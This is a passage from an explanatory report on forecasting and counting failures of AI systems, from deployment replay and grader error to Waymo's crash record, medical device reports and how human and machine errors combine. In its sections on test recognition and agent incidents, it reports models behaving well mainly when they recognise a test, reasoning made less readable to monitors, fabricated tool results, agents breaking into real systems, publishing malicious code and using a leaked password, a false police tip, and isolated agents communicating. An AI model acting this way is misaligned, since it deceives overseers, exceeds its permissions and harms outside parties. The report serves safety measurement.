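Angell and colleagues made a related forecast without extrapolating. They used their estimates for 30 percent of 7,725 queries to predict the chance that at least one of the other 70 percent had a risk above a given level. If a share F of the tested queries fall below that level, the chance that at least one of n new queries is above it is 1 − Fⁿ. The predictions were accurate, but the new set was only 2.3 times as large as the tested one, and the formula gives a probability of zero for any level above the highest risk in the tested set.

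### When the line bends

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of work by Jones and colleagues, compares the method to predicting how cold a lake is at depth from measurements near the surface. In summer, many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply within a few metres, and a line through measurements taken above it would miss the drop. The method could similarly miss a sharp rise in risk if a rare kind of prompt is much more dangerous than the rest.

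*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) traces the forecast's errors to three causes. First, the ten highest scores are a small sample, and their noise tends to push the forecast up. This would explain why most of Jones and colleagues' forecasts were too high. Second, the true curve may bend, which can push the forecast either way. Third, the test may lack a rare kind of input that deployment contains, which makes the forecast too low. In one of the paper's experiments, an agent had to cross a grid, and about 1 layout in 670 was full of traps. A test of 100 layouts has a 14 percent chance of including such a layout, but a deployment of 2,000 would include about three.

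They also tested their forecasts on real prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with ChatGPT models and agreed to share. On prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its answer with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was about 60 times too low for a set of 2,050, only about eight times as many.

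No forecaster can predict the risk of rare inputs if the common ones carry no information about it, so Schwarzer and Niekum change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test set and a large deployment set, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error. They block any adjustment that would make an input riskier, because otherwise the model could become predictable by failing everywhere. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this method reduced the squared error about 60-fold, or the error itself about eightfold. Training the model directly to keep the password reduced the squared error less than sixfold. In the grid experiment, the new method achieved a 14-fold reduction, which was no better than ordinary training for a higher score achieved.

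The method can work only if the training set contains some of the rare inputs, so it offers little protection against a kind of attack nobody has thought of. A certifier would also need to test the model on inputs the developer hadn't used to straighten the line.

### Replaying past conversations

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes Deployment Simulation, OpenAI's method for forecasting failure rates without assuming anything about the shape of the risk. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, with identifying details removed. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and have the new model write the next answer. Another model grades the answers, and the share it flags is the forecast. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real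 traffic to check the forecast.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, released between August 2025 and March 2026. The grader checked for 20 behaviours: 11 kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and 9 kinds of misconduct, such as inventing a tool's result or claiming to work in the background.

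GPT-5.4 is the only model for which the researchers fixed their forecasts before seeing the outcomes. They registered a first set on March 6, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, when the model was already in use but nobody on the team had looked at the results. After looking, they corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured the new method.

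In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the company gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, with the largest errors roughly ten times larger. This figure includes the earlier releases, for which the researchers made their forecasts in hindsight. Some of the results for GPT-5.4, in flagged answers per 100,000, show how uneven the method was:

| Behaviour | Replay forecast | Rate for the previous model | Actual rate |
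|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 198.2 | 65.0 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 25.0 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 25.1 | 17.9 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 36.5 | 56.0 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 127.2 | 267.7 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 1.7 | 11.0 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast of its rate was 21 times too low, whereas using the previous model's rate would have given an estimate about three times too low.

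Replay beat this no-change assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score was slightly worse. OpenAI emphasises the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and replay did better on 8 of those. It did better on 3 of the other 9. Selecting the behaviours that changed puts a forecast of no change at a disadvantage, and nobody knows before release which behaviours will change.

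Replay did better than OpenAI's usual tests, which use difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Among the cases with large changes over three releases, replay correctly predicted whether harmful content would become more or less common 12 times out of 13, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. It also gave the more accurate rate for 6 of the 9 kinds of content that both methods covered in GPT-5.4. Chance alone would produce an advantage that large about 5 percent of the time. For the forecasts made before release, that probability was 13 percent, so the evidence that replay predicts rates better is still weak.

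To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own traffic through GPT-5.4. The rates should have matched those in real use, but for some behaviours they were far off. Without this mismatch, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that the mismatch came from a difference between the simulation software and the software that serves users, and they have since fixed that difference. If they are right, later forecasts should be much better, but confirming this will take another release.

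Replay is harder for agents, because the result of each step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, the researchers had another model simulate the tools, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time and a database of past tool results. When a detector had to pick the real run from a pair of one real and one simulated run, it chose the simulated one 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. When the simulating model lacked these aids, the detector chose the simulated run only 11.6 percent of the time.

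OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reports. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees, in which the new model received about 53 percent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. The company cautions that its employees' work differs from customers' work.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Replay should reduce this problem, since the prompts come from real users. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed finished conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked it whether each was a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its conduct, and for any thoughts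 about how graders or overseers would judge it.

| Source of conversations | Copy calls it a test | Reasoning mentions a test of conduct | Reasoning considers graders or overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replay | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
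| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

The copy relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Its near-perfect score therefore shows that GPT-5.2 can recognise these tests when asked, but not that it thinks about being tested while it works. On the mathematics test, the model's reasoning almost never mentioned being tested.

Replay looks much more like real use than like any of the ordinary tests. But this was an easy case, because GPT-5.2 was answering conversations it had taken part in before. With a newer model, the earlier answers in the conversation would come from an older model, which might reveal the replay. Similar rates also don't prove that a model can't distinguish replay from real use, and only the coding study required a detector to choose between a real and a simulated run.

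### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside auditors can't see a company's private traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Auditors usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misconduct from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

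Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five models. Errors were about 37 times larger for six behaviours related to tools and long tasks, such as falsely claiming to have finished the work. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had no more than two user messages, and 3 percent were a single greeting, so there was little tool use or long work to replay. The sample is also too small to detect rare failures reliably. By the 3/n rule, a behaviour must occur in about 3 of every 100,000 conversations to have a 95 percent chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000.

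WildChat is therefore useful for a rough comparison of chatbots, but not for certifying an agent. Its value for other companies' models is also uncertain, because only OpenAI has checked it against private traffic, and the conversations came from users of OpenAI's models.

### False flags

Both methods need a grader, and when a behaviour is rare, even a small grader error rate can produce more false flags than true ones. Suppose a behaviour occurs 10 times in 100,000 answers, and the grader catches every case but also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of clean answers. It then raises 10 true flags and about 100 false ones, so the measured rate is about 11 times the true rate.

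If the tester knows the grader's error rates, the true rate follows from

true rate = (share flagged − f) / (s − f),

where f is the share of clean answers that the grader flags and s is the share of real cases that it catches. But the correction is fragile. If the tester believes that f is 0.11 percent when it is really 0.10, the corrected rate comes out as zero. Pinning f down to within 10 percent takes about 100 false flags, which means checking about 100,000 clean answers by hand.

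Using the same grader to produce the forecast and measure the outcome can make the forecast look more accurate than it is. Suppose the replay contains 10 real cases per 100,000, actual use contains 20, and the grader wrongly flags about 100 more in each. The grader would report about 110 and 120, so a forecast that was off by a factor of two would appear to be off by 9 percent.

OpenAI's graders must raise far fewer false flags than the one in this example, at least for some behaviours. The self-harm grader flagged only 3.7 answers per 100,000 from GPT-5.4, so its rate of false flags can't be higher than that. Most of those flags could still be false. Williams and colleagues state that their rates describe what the graders flagged, and that the graders may be imperfect.

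Few answers are flagged, so people can review them and remove the false flags. Missed cases are much harder to find. If the grader in the example caught only five of the ten real cases, the other five would be among nearly 100,000 unflagged answers.

Graders may also miss more misconduct as models change. Several graders rely on the model's written reasoning, for example to distinguish a deliberate falsehood from a mistake. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write incriminating things in its reasoning. OpenAI also used that reasoning to judge misbehaviour in the coding replay, so some of the 53 percent drop in serious flags could come from misbehaviour that the grader could no longer detect.

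### What past traffic leaves out

Replaying past conversations can reveal only the failures those conversations provoke. OpenAI doesn't expect its simulations to measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Developers could measure rarer behaviours by replaying more of the risky conversations and correcting for their overrepresentation, as in importance sampling, but only if they know which conversations are risky.

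The ChatGPT study left out business accounts, developers who connect to the models through their own software, conversations with attached files, and anyone who had opted out of data sharing. Its forecasts may not hold for these users and conversations.

Failures involving new tools are harder to forecast. Suppose a release adds a tool that people use in 1 percent of conversations, and the model misuses it in 1 of every 100 of those. That adds 10 failures per 100,000 conversations, and a replay of older traffic would forecast none of them. Williams and colleagues warn that their results come from a series of similar models, so they don't show how the method would cope with a sudden jump in what models can do.

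People also use the same model differently over time, as the seasons and the news change and new ways around safeguards spread. OpenAI found that the rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next, although changes to the model's instructions may explain part of this. Using only the most recent conversations should help with gradual shifts.

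Extrapolation has the same weakness, because Jones and colleagues drew their test and deployment queries from the same source. They suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the queries people actually send, so that the developer can see the highest elicitation probability rising before the first failure. This works if risky queries become more common gradually, but if a new way around the safeguards spreads within hours, the developer may not notice it until an incident occurs.

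## Failure records of systems in use

Once a system is in use, its operator can count failures instead of forecasting them. Turning the count into a failure rate requires a record of exposure, such as miles driven or scans read, over the same period and under the same conditions. To judge whether the rate is good, a certifier needs a comparison group whose failures were counted the same way. Reporting also needs to be mandatory, because a company that can choose what to report has a reason to leave out its worst failures.

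Driverless taxis come closest to meeting these requirements. Since 2021 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required companies to report crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems. It does not require them to report mileage, and few do. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has the best failure data and publishes its mileage voluntarily.

### Waymo's 271 million miles

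Through June 2026, Waymo's cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US metropolitan areas. In its own analysis, Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same places. That is about 183 injury crashes over a distance in which human drivers would have had about 1,024. A crash counts if it hurts anyone, inside or outside the car, no matter who was at fault.

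Waymo's researchers built the human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven. They included only passenger vehicles, excluded freeways, and counted crashed vehicles instead of crashes. A collision between two human drivers adds two vehicles to the human count, while a collision between a Waymo and a human driver adds only one to Waymo's. Nationally, 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022 involved 10.5 million vehicles, so dividing crashes by miles would understate the human rate by 44 percent.

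The researchers weighted each part of a city by how much Waymo drives there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. They then divided the human injury rate from police data by 0.68, because police never hear of an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes. Without that correction, Waymo's reduction would be about 74 percent.

| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction |
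|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

The overall reduction is based on 183 crashes, so chance makes it uncertain by only about three percentage points either way. Errors in the benchmark could matter more. The human rate varies more than threefold between cities, while Waymo's varies by less than a factor of two, so the reduction in each city depends mostly on the benchmark. Waymo acknowledges that it can't adjust for the time of day and that underreporting may vary from place to place. Its count of crashes in which an airbag went off is a useful check because it involves no correction for underreporting, and the reduction in those crashes is also 82 percent.

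The human drivers in the benchmark include drunk, tired and distracted ones, so it is the right comparison for estimating how injuries change when Waymo's cars replace average drivers. A regulator might prefer to compare the cars with sober, attentive drivers, but nobody knows how many miles those people drive.

The average also hides large differences between kinds of crash. Human drivers would have had 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, and Waymo had 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures are 169 and 88. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes.

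### What outside researchers found

Waymo's method has passed peer review, and anyone can download the mileage and the list of crashes to repeat the calculation. The main independent study, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body that US insurers fund. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. It found 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people report to the police, and 81 percent fewer injury crashes.

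The first figure depends on judgement. Companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, so the researchers decided for each incident whether a reasonable person would have called the police. Of 736 crashes from all companies, 22 percent met this test. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to apply a similar written test, which about 27 percent met. If Waymo's count rose in proportion, to about 79, its rate would still be 61 percent below the rate for human drivers.

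Results for single cities vary more. In San Francisco, IIHS found 35 percent fewer reportable crashes, while Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes. In Austin, IIHS found a reportable crash rate slightly above the human rate, but the sample was small. The studies count different crashes over different periods, so they don't contradict each other, but neither supports a precise claim about one city.

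Empty cars complicate the injury figures because they have no occupants to hurt, and Jang found that 52 percent of driverless crashes happened with nobody in the vehicle. Among the crashes used to compare severity, 28 percent of driverless ones injured someone, rising to 44 percent when a passenger was aboard. If all of Waymo's crashes had caused injuries at the higher rate, it would have had about 285 injury crashes instead of 183, still 72 percent below the benchmark. This correction is rough because trips with passengers may follow different routes at different times. Waymo points out that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is aboard, so the airbag comparison doesn't have this problem.

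Newer cars don't explain much of the advantage either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that, in an insurance study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, injury claims were 92 percent lower than for all human drivers and 90 percent lower than for drivers of the latest cars. This study is less independent than the one by IIHS because Waymo took part in it.

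The federal crash reports are easy to misread. Waymo enters "none" as the driver type for a driverless car, but Cruise, a former competitor, entered a remote operator. When Jang selected the crashes from 2021 to 2024 with no driver of any kind, 455 of the 456 were Waymo's. Towing is a poor sign of severity, because companies tow a car that can't resume driving by itself even when the damage is slight. Companies also write the descriptions of their own crashes, and at least 18 percent of the descriptions of crashes in which an airbag deployed don't mention the airbag.

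There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer injury crashes than average drivers on the same streets, but the comparison covers no freeways and no cities with much snow. Quartz (2026) also cites analysts who note that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has already mapped.

### What the record can show about deaths

US drivers have caused about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At that rate, they would cause 3.0 to 3.8 deaths over 271.3 million miles. If Waymo's cars were as deadly as average drivers, they would have a 2 to 5 percent chance of covering that distance without a death. A record of no deaths would therefore only just show that the cars are no worse than average drivers, as Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million miles implies. One death would make the result inconclusive,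 because equally deadly cars would have one death or none 11 to 20 percent of the time.

These figures are approximate. The national rate includes rural roads and freeways, where speeds are higher, and it counts people killed, while Waymo counts its own vehicles involved in crashes.

Waymo combines deaths with serious injuries in its published comparison with human drivers, because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. Its cars had about three crashes in this category, compared with 58 for human drivers. That is good evidence that its cars have fewer severe crashes, which probably means fewer deaths. But the count alone doesn't establish that there are fewer deaths, because if all three crashes had been fatal, the death rate would be close to the human one.

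The record also mixes many versions of the software. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles by the end of 2025, so more than a third of the total comes from the first half of 2026. Waymo argues that splitting the miles by version would leave too few for useful statistics. This is true, but the combined record reflects the average of past versions and is weaker evidence about the one now on the road.

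### One mistake across a fleet

On April 19, 2026, five Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Another had done so eight days earlier. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed freeway lanes. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, attributes the incidents to software that either failed to recognise the construction zones or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

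Thousands of cars run the same software, so one mistake can recur wherever the same situation does. This is called a common-cause failure. If seven cars misread the same row of cones, that is closer to one failed trial than to seven. Likewise, if a thousand cars pass a closed ramp correctly, that is mainly evidence that the software can handle that ramp.

Shared software also lets a company repair every car quickly. Waymo began installing an update on June 16 and had it on all its driverless cars by June 29. But the problem returned. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. In a separate incident on November 6, a Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic.

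California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways on November 11. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles called them an "imminent hazard" to public safety, citing the workers and equipment in construction zones (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in all its markets, its second freeway pause of the year (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). Its cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets.

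On November 19, Waymo filed two recalls that appear to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo has no permanent remedy for that fault yet, so it is keeping the cars off freeways for now. The other concerns hand signals from police and emergency workers. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) describes the collision that preceded it, in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating the software for that fault on November 6.

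No one could have predicted the freeway incidents from the 82 percent reduction in injury crashes. Waymo's benchmark excludes freeways, and the company says that none of the closed-lane events in the autumn caused a collision or an injury, so a count of injury crashes would not include them. There is also no good human comparison, because police crash records omit drivers who enter a closed lane and leave it without hitting anything.

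Regulators still had good reason to act. Waymo's two closed-lane recalls describe 24 events between April and November. Even if none of them led to a collision, the zero-failure bound would put the upper limit on the collision rate in such events at about 12 percent. The true limit is higher because the events were not independent.

Waymo's school bus recall is a second example of a repair that may not have worked. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* covers cars that passed stopped buses while running software released on or after August 20, 2025 and before the November 5 release. Those dates suggest that an update introduced the fault. In November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the remedy had failed, because most of the violations it knew of happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix. A low average crash rate is therefore weak evidence that a specific fault is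 gone. For stronger evidence, the certifier needs a count of how often the repaired cars have met the same situation.

### Cars that a driver supervises

Most automated driving on public roads is done with a person at the wheel. Systems such as Ford's BlueCruise steer and control speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. IIHS warns that this work is monotonous and that many drivers trust the systems too much. A crash record for such a car describes the car and driver together.

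Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles and drivers correct 99 out of 100 of these mistakes. The car and driver together then crash once in a million miles, but without a driver the car would crash a hundred times as often. The crash record doesn't show this because it doesn't separate the software's mistakes from the drivers' corrections.

The available data are also weak. Most crash reports for these systems come from Tesla, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes this mainly to the size of Tesla's fleet. To calculate a crash rate, analysts would need to know how many miles people drove with the system on. They would also need to know on which roads, because drivers tend to use such systems on freeways, where crashes are less frequent.

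Crash records can make a driving system look safer than it is if people use it mostly on safer roads. In an invented example, people crash once per million miles on freeways and three times per million miles on city streets. If they drive half their miles on each, they average two crashes per million miles. If they then use a system that has no effect on safety, and 90 percent of their miles with it are on freeways, the record with the system on would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 crashes per million miles. That is 40 percent below their average, even though the system prevented no crashes.

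Companies that test self-driving cars with a safety driver often count disengagements, times when the driver takes over or the software hands back control. California has long collected these counts from companies testing on its roads. Disengagements are much more common than crashes, which makes them appealing as a measure of reliability, but the counts depend heavily on what the company tells its drivers to do.

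For example, one company might tell its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt. They do so once in 1,000 miles, and one in 100 of these disengagements prevents a crash. A second company tells its drivers to wait as long as they can. They take over once in 10,000 miles, and one in five disengagements prevents a crash. The second company has a tenth as many disengagements per mile, but without a driver its software would have crashed once in 50,000 miles, and the first company's once in 100,000.

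Disengagement counts also fall when a company tests on easier roads, and they leave out every case where the driver should have taken over but didn't. To make the counts useful, analysts have to reconstruct what the car would have done if the driver hadn't taken over. That reconstruction can be wrong, as can the safety monitors that Salako and Muhammad studied.

### Medical devices and incident databases

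In medicine, some device failures must be reported, but there is usually no count of how much the devices were used. In the United States, manufacturers must tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) when a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or malfunctions in a way that could do so if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but reporting is mostly voluntary for individual doctors. None of them has to state how many patients the device has been used on, and the FDA cautions against using the reports to calculate or compare failure rates.

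If one program for reading scans has 20 failure reports from ten million scans and another has five from 100,000, their rates are 2 and 50 reports per million scans. The program with fewer reports has 25 times the failure rate.

Many AI errors go unreported. If a program and a radiologist both miss a tumour, the patient may learn of it a year later, when nobody connects the missed diagnosis with the software. A program that freezes is easier to notice. Adverse-event reports therefore probably overrepresent visible breakdowns relative to wrong answers that looked normal, although wrong answers are the more serious concern with a diagnostic program.

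Recalls have similar limits. A recall shows that someone found a defect and that the manufacturer acted on it. A product may have no recalls because it is reliable or because hospitals hardly use it. The number of recalls is also a poor measure of how many patients were affected, since one recall can cover a single hospital or every copy of a program.

General AI incident databases are based on even less information. The AI Incident Database and the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development draw largely on news coverage, so they contain the failures that journalists chose to report. If the number of incidents doubles while use triples, the failure rate has fallen by a third, but the database shows only the doubling. These databases can help testers find kinds of failure they had not considered, but can't show how often any of them happens.

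### Incidents with AI agents

The records for AI agents consist mostly of what developers choose to disclose. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's report of July 30, 2026 that three of its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a partner's configuration error had given them access. Anthropic at first judged the break-ins to be closer to operational failures, since the models seemed to have mistaken their targets for part of a simulation.

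On September 9, after finding a fourth incident, Anthropic changed its assessment. It concluded that it had relied too much on the models' stated beliefs, and that the models had explained away considerable evidence that the internet was real and acted recklessly to complete the task. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious code in a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used a password leaked from one of them to enter a company's live database.

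The revision shows how much a failure count depends on who classifies the events. In the first reading, the main cause was the test setup. In the second, the models' conduct was also a cause. Anthropic acknowledged that it had not learned of this behaviour from its audits before release.

Some incidents also happen in routine use. Anthropic asked a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a page about an unsolved killing, it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about someone it claimed to remember seeing. A spam filter caught the message. If an outside safeguard stops a mistake before anyone notices, the mistake may never enter a failure record.

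Researchers can learn more from an incident by replaying it. During tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a real software project. Anthropic later reran the same situation many times with its models. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of runs, and newer models in 0 to 13 percent. Anthropic doubts that the newer models' better behaviour is explained by their recognising a test. The institute considers that explanation possible, since those models mention being evaluated far more often.

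Even a trustworthy replay gives the failure rate in only one situation. To estimate the rate in ordinary use, a certifier would also need to count the tasks agents carry out and measure how often that situation arises in them.

Counting tasks may not be enough if agents influence one another. METR reported in August 2026 that OpenAI agents meant to be isolated had communicated during an evaluation. A thousand runs of such agents may provide far less evidence than a thousand independent trials.

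## How human and machine errors combine

The crash record of a car that a driver supervises reflects both the software's mistakes and the driver's corrections. To predict how the car and driver would perform with new software or a less careful driver, an analyst needs a model of how human and machine errors combine. The combined effect depends on how often the person and the machine fail on the same cases, and on how much the machine changes what the person does.

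### The chance that both miss

Suppose a person and an AI each look for hazards, and a warning from either is enough. A hazard then gets through only if both miss it. If the person misses a share h of hazards and the AI misses a share a,

P(both miss) = h × a + covariance.

The covariance is the amount by which the rate of joint misses exceeds the rate expected if human and machine errors were independent. It equals ρ × √(h(1 − h) × a(1 − a)), where h and a are the human and machine miss rates and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is zero when the errors are independent.

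In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) defends the use of imperfect AI in laboratories by assuming that human and machine errors are independent. The LabSafety Bench test's designers had judged current models unsafe for laboratory use because none scored above 70 percent at identifying hazards. Radpour objects that researchers don't have to rely on the model alone. A researcher who catches 80 percent of hazards and an AI that catches 70 percent would together miss only 0.2 × 0.3 = 6 percent. If the researcher is tired and catches half, the pair would miss 15 percent, compared with 50 percent for the researcher alone.

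If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, the first pair would miss 0.06 + 0.3 × √(0.2 × 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) = 11.5 percent, nearly twice the 6 percent expected with independent errors. In the worst case, the AI misses everything the researcher misses, and the pair does no better than the researcher alone. We can therefore infer little from a score of 70 percent about how much the AI would help. Radpour accepts that the benefit depends on weakly correlated errors, and expects them because a model doesn't get tired or develop tunnel vision. That is a good reason to expect a person and a model to have different lapses of attention, but both may still miss a hazard that is hard to recognise.

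### Why the same cases are hard for both

Separately written programs also tend to fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson's 27 versions did. In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed mathematically why this happens even when the programmers never speak to each other. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, explain the argument. Let θ(x) be the chance that a newly written program fails on input x. On that one input, two separately written programs both fail with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all the inputs in use, this gives

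P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too. In an example with five possible inputs, one program fails on 0.58 percent of uses and two programs both fail on 0.37 percent, about 110 times the rate expected if their failures were independent.

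Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to teams that use different methods, A and B, and so find different inputs hard:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The same formula applies to a person and an AI. Suppose half of a laboratory's hazards are obvious and half are obscure. The researcher catches every obvious hazard but misses 40 percent of the obscure ones, while the AI misses 2 percent of the obvious ones and 58 percent of the obscure ones. Their overall miss rates are still 20 and 30 percent. Even if neither knows what the other found, they both miss 0.5 × 0.40 × 0.58 = 11.6 percent of hazards, about the same share as with the correlation of 0.3.

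If the AI's strengths were reversed, it would miss 58 percent of the plain hazards and 2 percent of the obscure ones. Its score on a benchmark with the same mix of hazards would not change, but the pair would miss only 0.4 percent of them. A developer might therefore do better with a less accurate AI that is good at what people find hard. But nobody can assume such a match. Littlewood and colleagues report a negative correlation between failures in only one rather contrived experiment, and conclude that engineers have to measure the dependence.

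### When the person sees the machine's answer

So far we have assumed that the machine doesn't affect how the person works. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) dropped that assumption in a study of breast-cancer screening, *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. A program marks suspicious features on an X-ray, and a specialist, called the reader, decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The program's makers intended the reader to examine the X-ray without the marks first and then check them, so that a feature would go unnoticed only if both the reader and the program missed it.

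Strigini and colleagues doubted that readers work this way. Noticing a feature and judging it may not be separate steps, and a reader may judge a feature differently because the program marked it. They therefore gave the reader two error rates, one for each state of the machine:

P(reader wrong) = P(machine right) × P(reader wrong, given machine right) + P(machine wrong) × P(reader wrong, given machine wrong).

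Their illustration uses invented but realistic figures for patients who have cancer:

| Cancers | Share in the clinic | Program misses | Reader misses when the program is right | Reader misses when the program is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Together, the reader and the program miss 18.9 percent of cancers. Making the program ten times better on easy cancers would lower this only to 18.7 percent, while the same improvement on difficult cancers would lower it to 17.1 percent. Even with a perfect program, the rate would be 16.6 percent, because readers miss some cancers that the program has marked. The rate also depends on the mix of cases. In a trial where a fifth of the cancers were difficult, the same reader and program would miss 23.5 percent.

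The gap between the last two columns is 4 points for easy cancers and 50 points for difficult ones. The program's influence on the reader could explain the larger gap. Another possible explanation is that some cases in the difficult group may be harder than others, and the reader and the program would both tend to fail on those even if the program had no influence. To separate the two explanations, researchers need to record the reader's judgement before showing the program's.

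### How a machine changes the person's errors

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to overlook what it fails to flag, when one's own judgement would have been better. A radiologist may miss a tumour because the program did not mark it, or an accountant may accept a wrong total because the program produced it. On cases the machine gets wrong, this bias makes people err more often than they would without the machine.

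Stein's *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment* (2026) reports that experts in aviation, medicine and nuclear power who use even highly accurate systems verify less, consider fewer explanations and become less likely to notice when the automation fails. The effect of automation also varies between people. *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, by Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, found that a mammography program helped readers who were weaker at telling cancer from healthy tissue but hindered stronger ones.

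Vigilance also declines when people watch for something rare. A reviewer who checks 100 answers a day from an AI that errs once in 1,000 will encounter an error about once every ten working days, and less often if the AI improves. However, people may not always become less vigilant as a machine improves. Strigini and colleagues point out that under 1 percent of screened patients have cancer, so readers might never notice that the program had begun to miss fewer cases.

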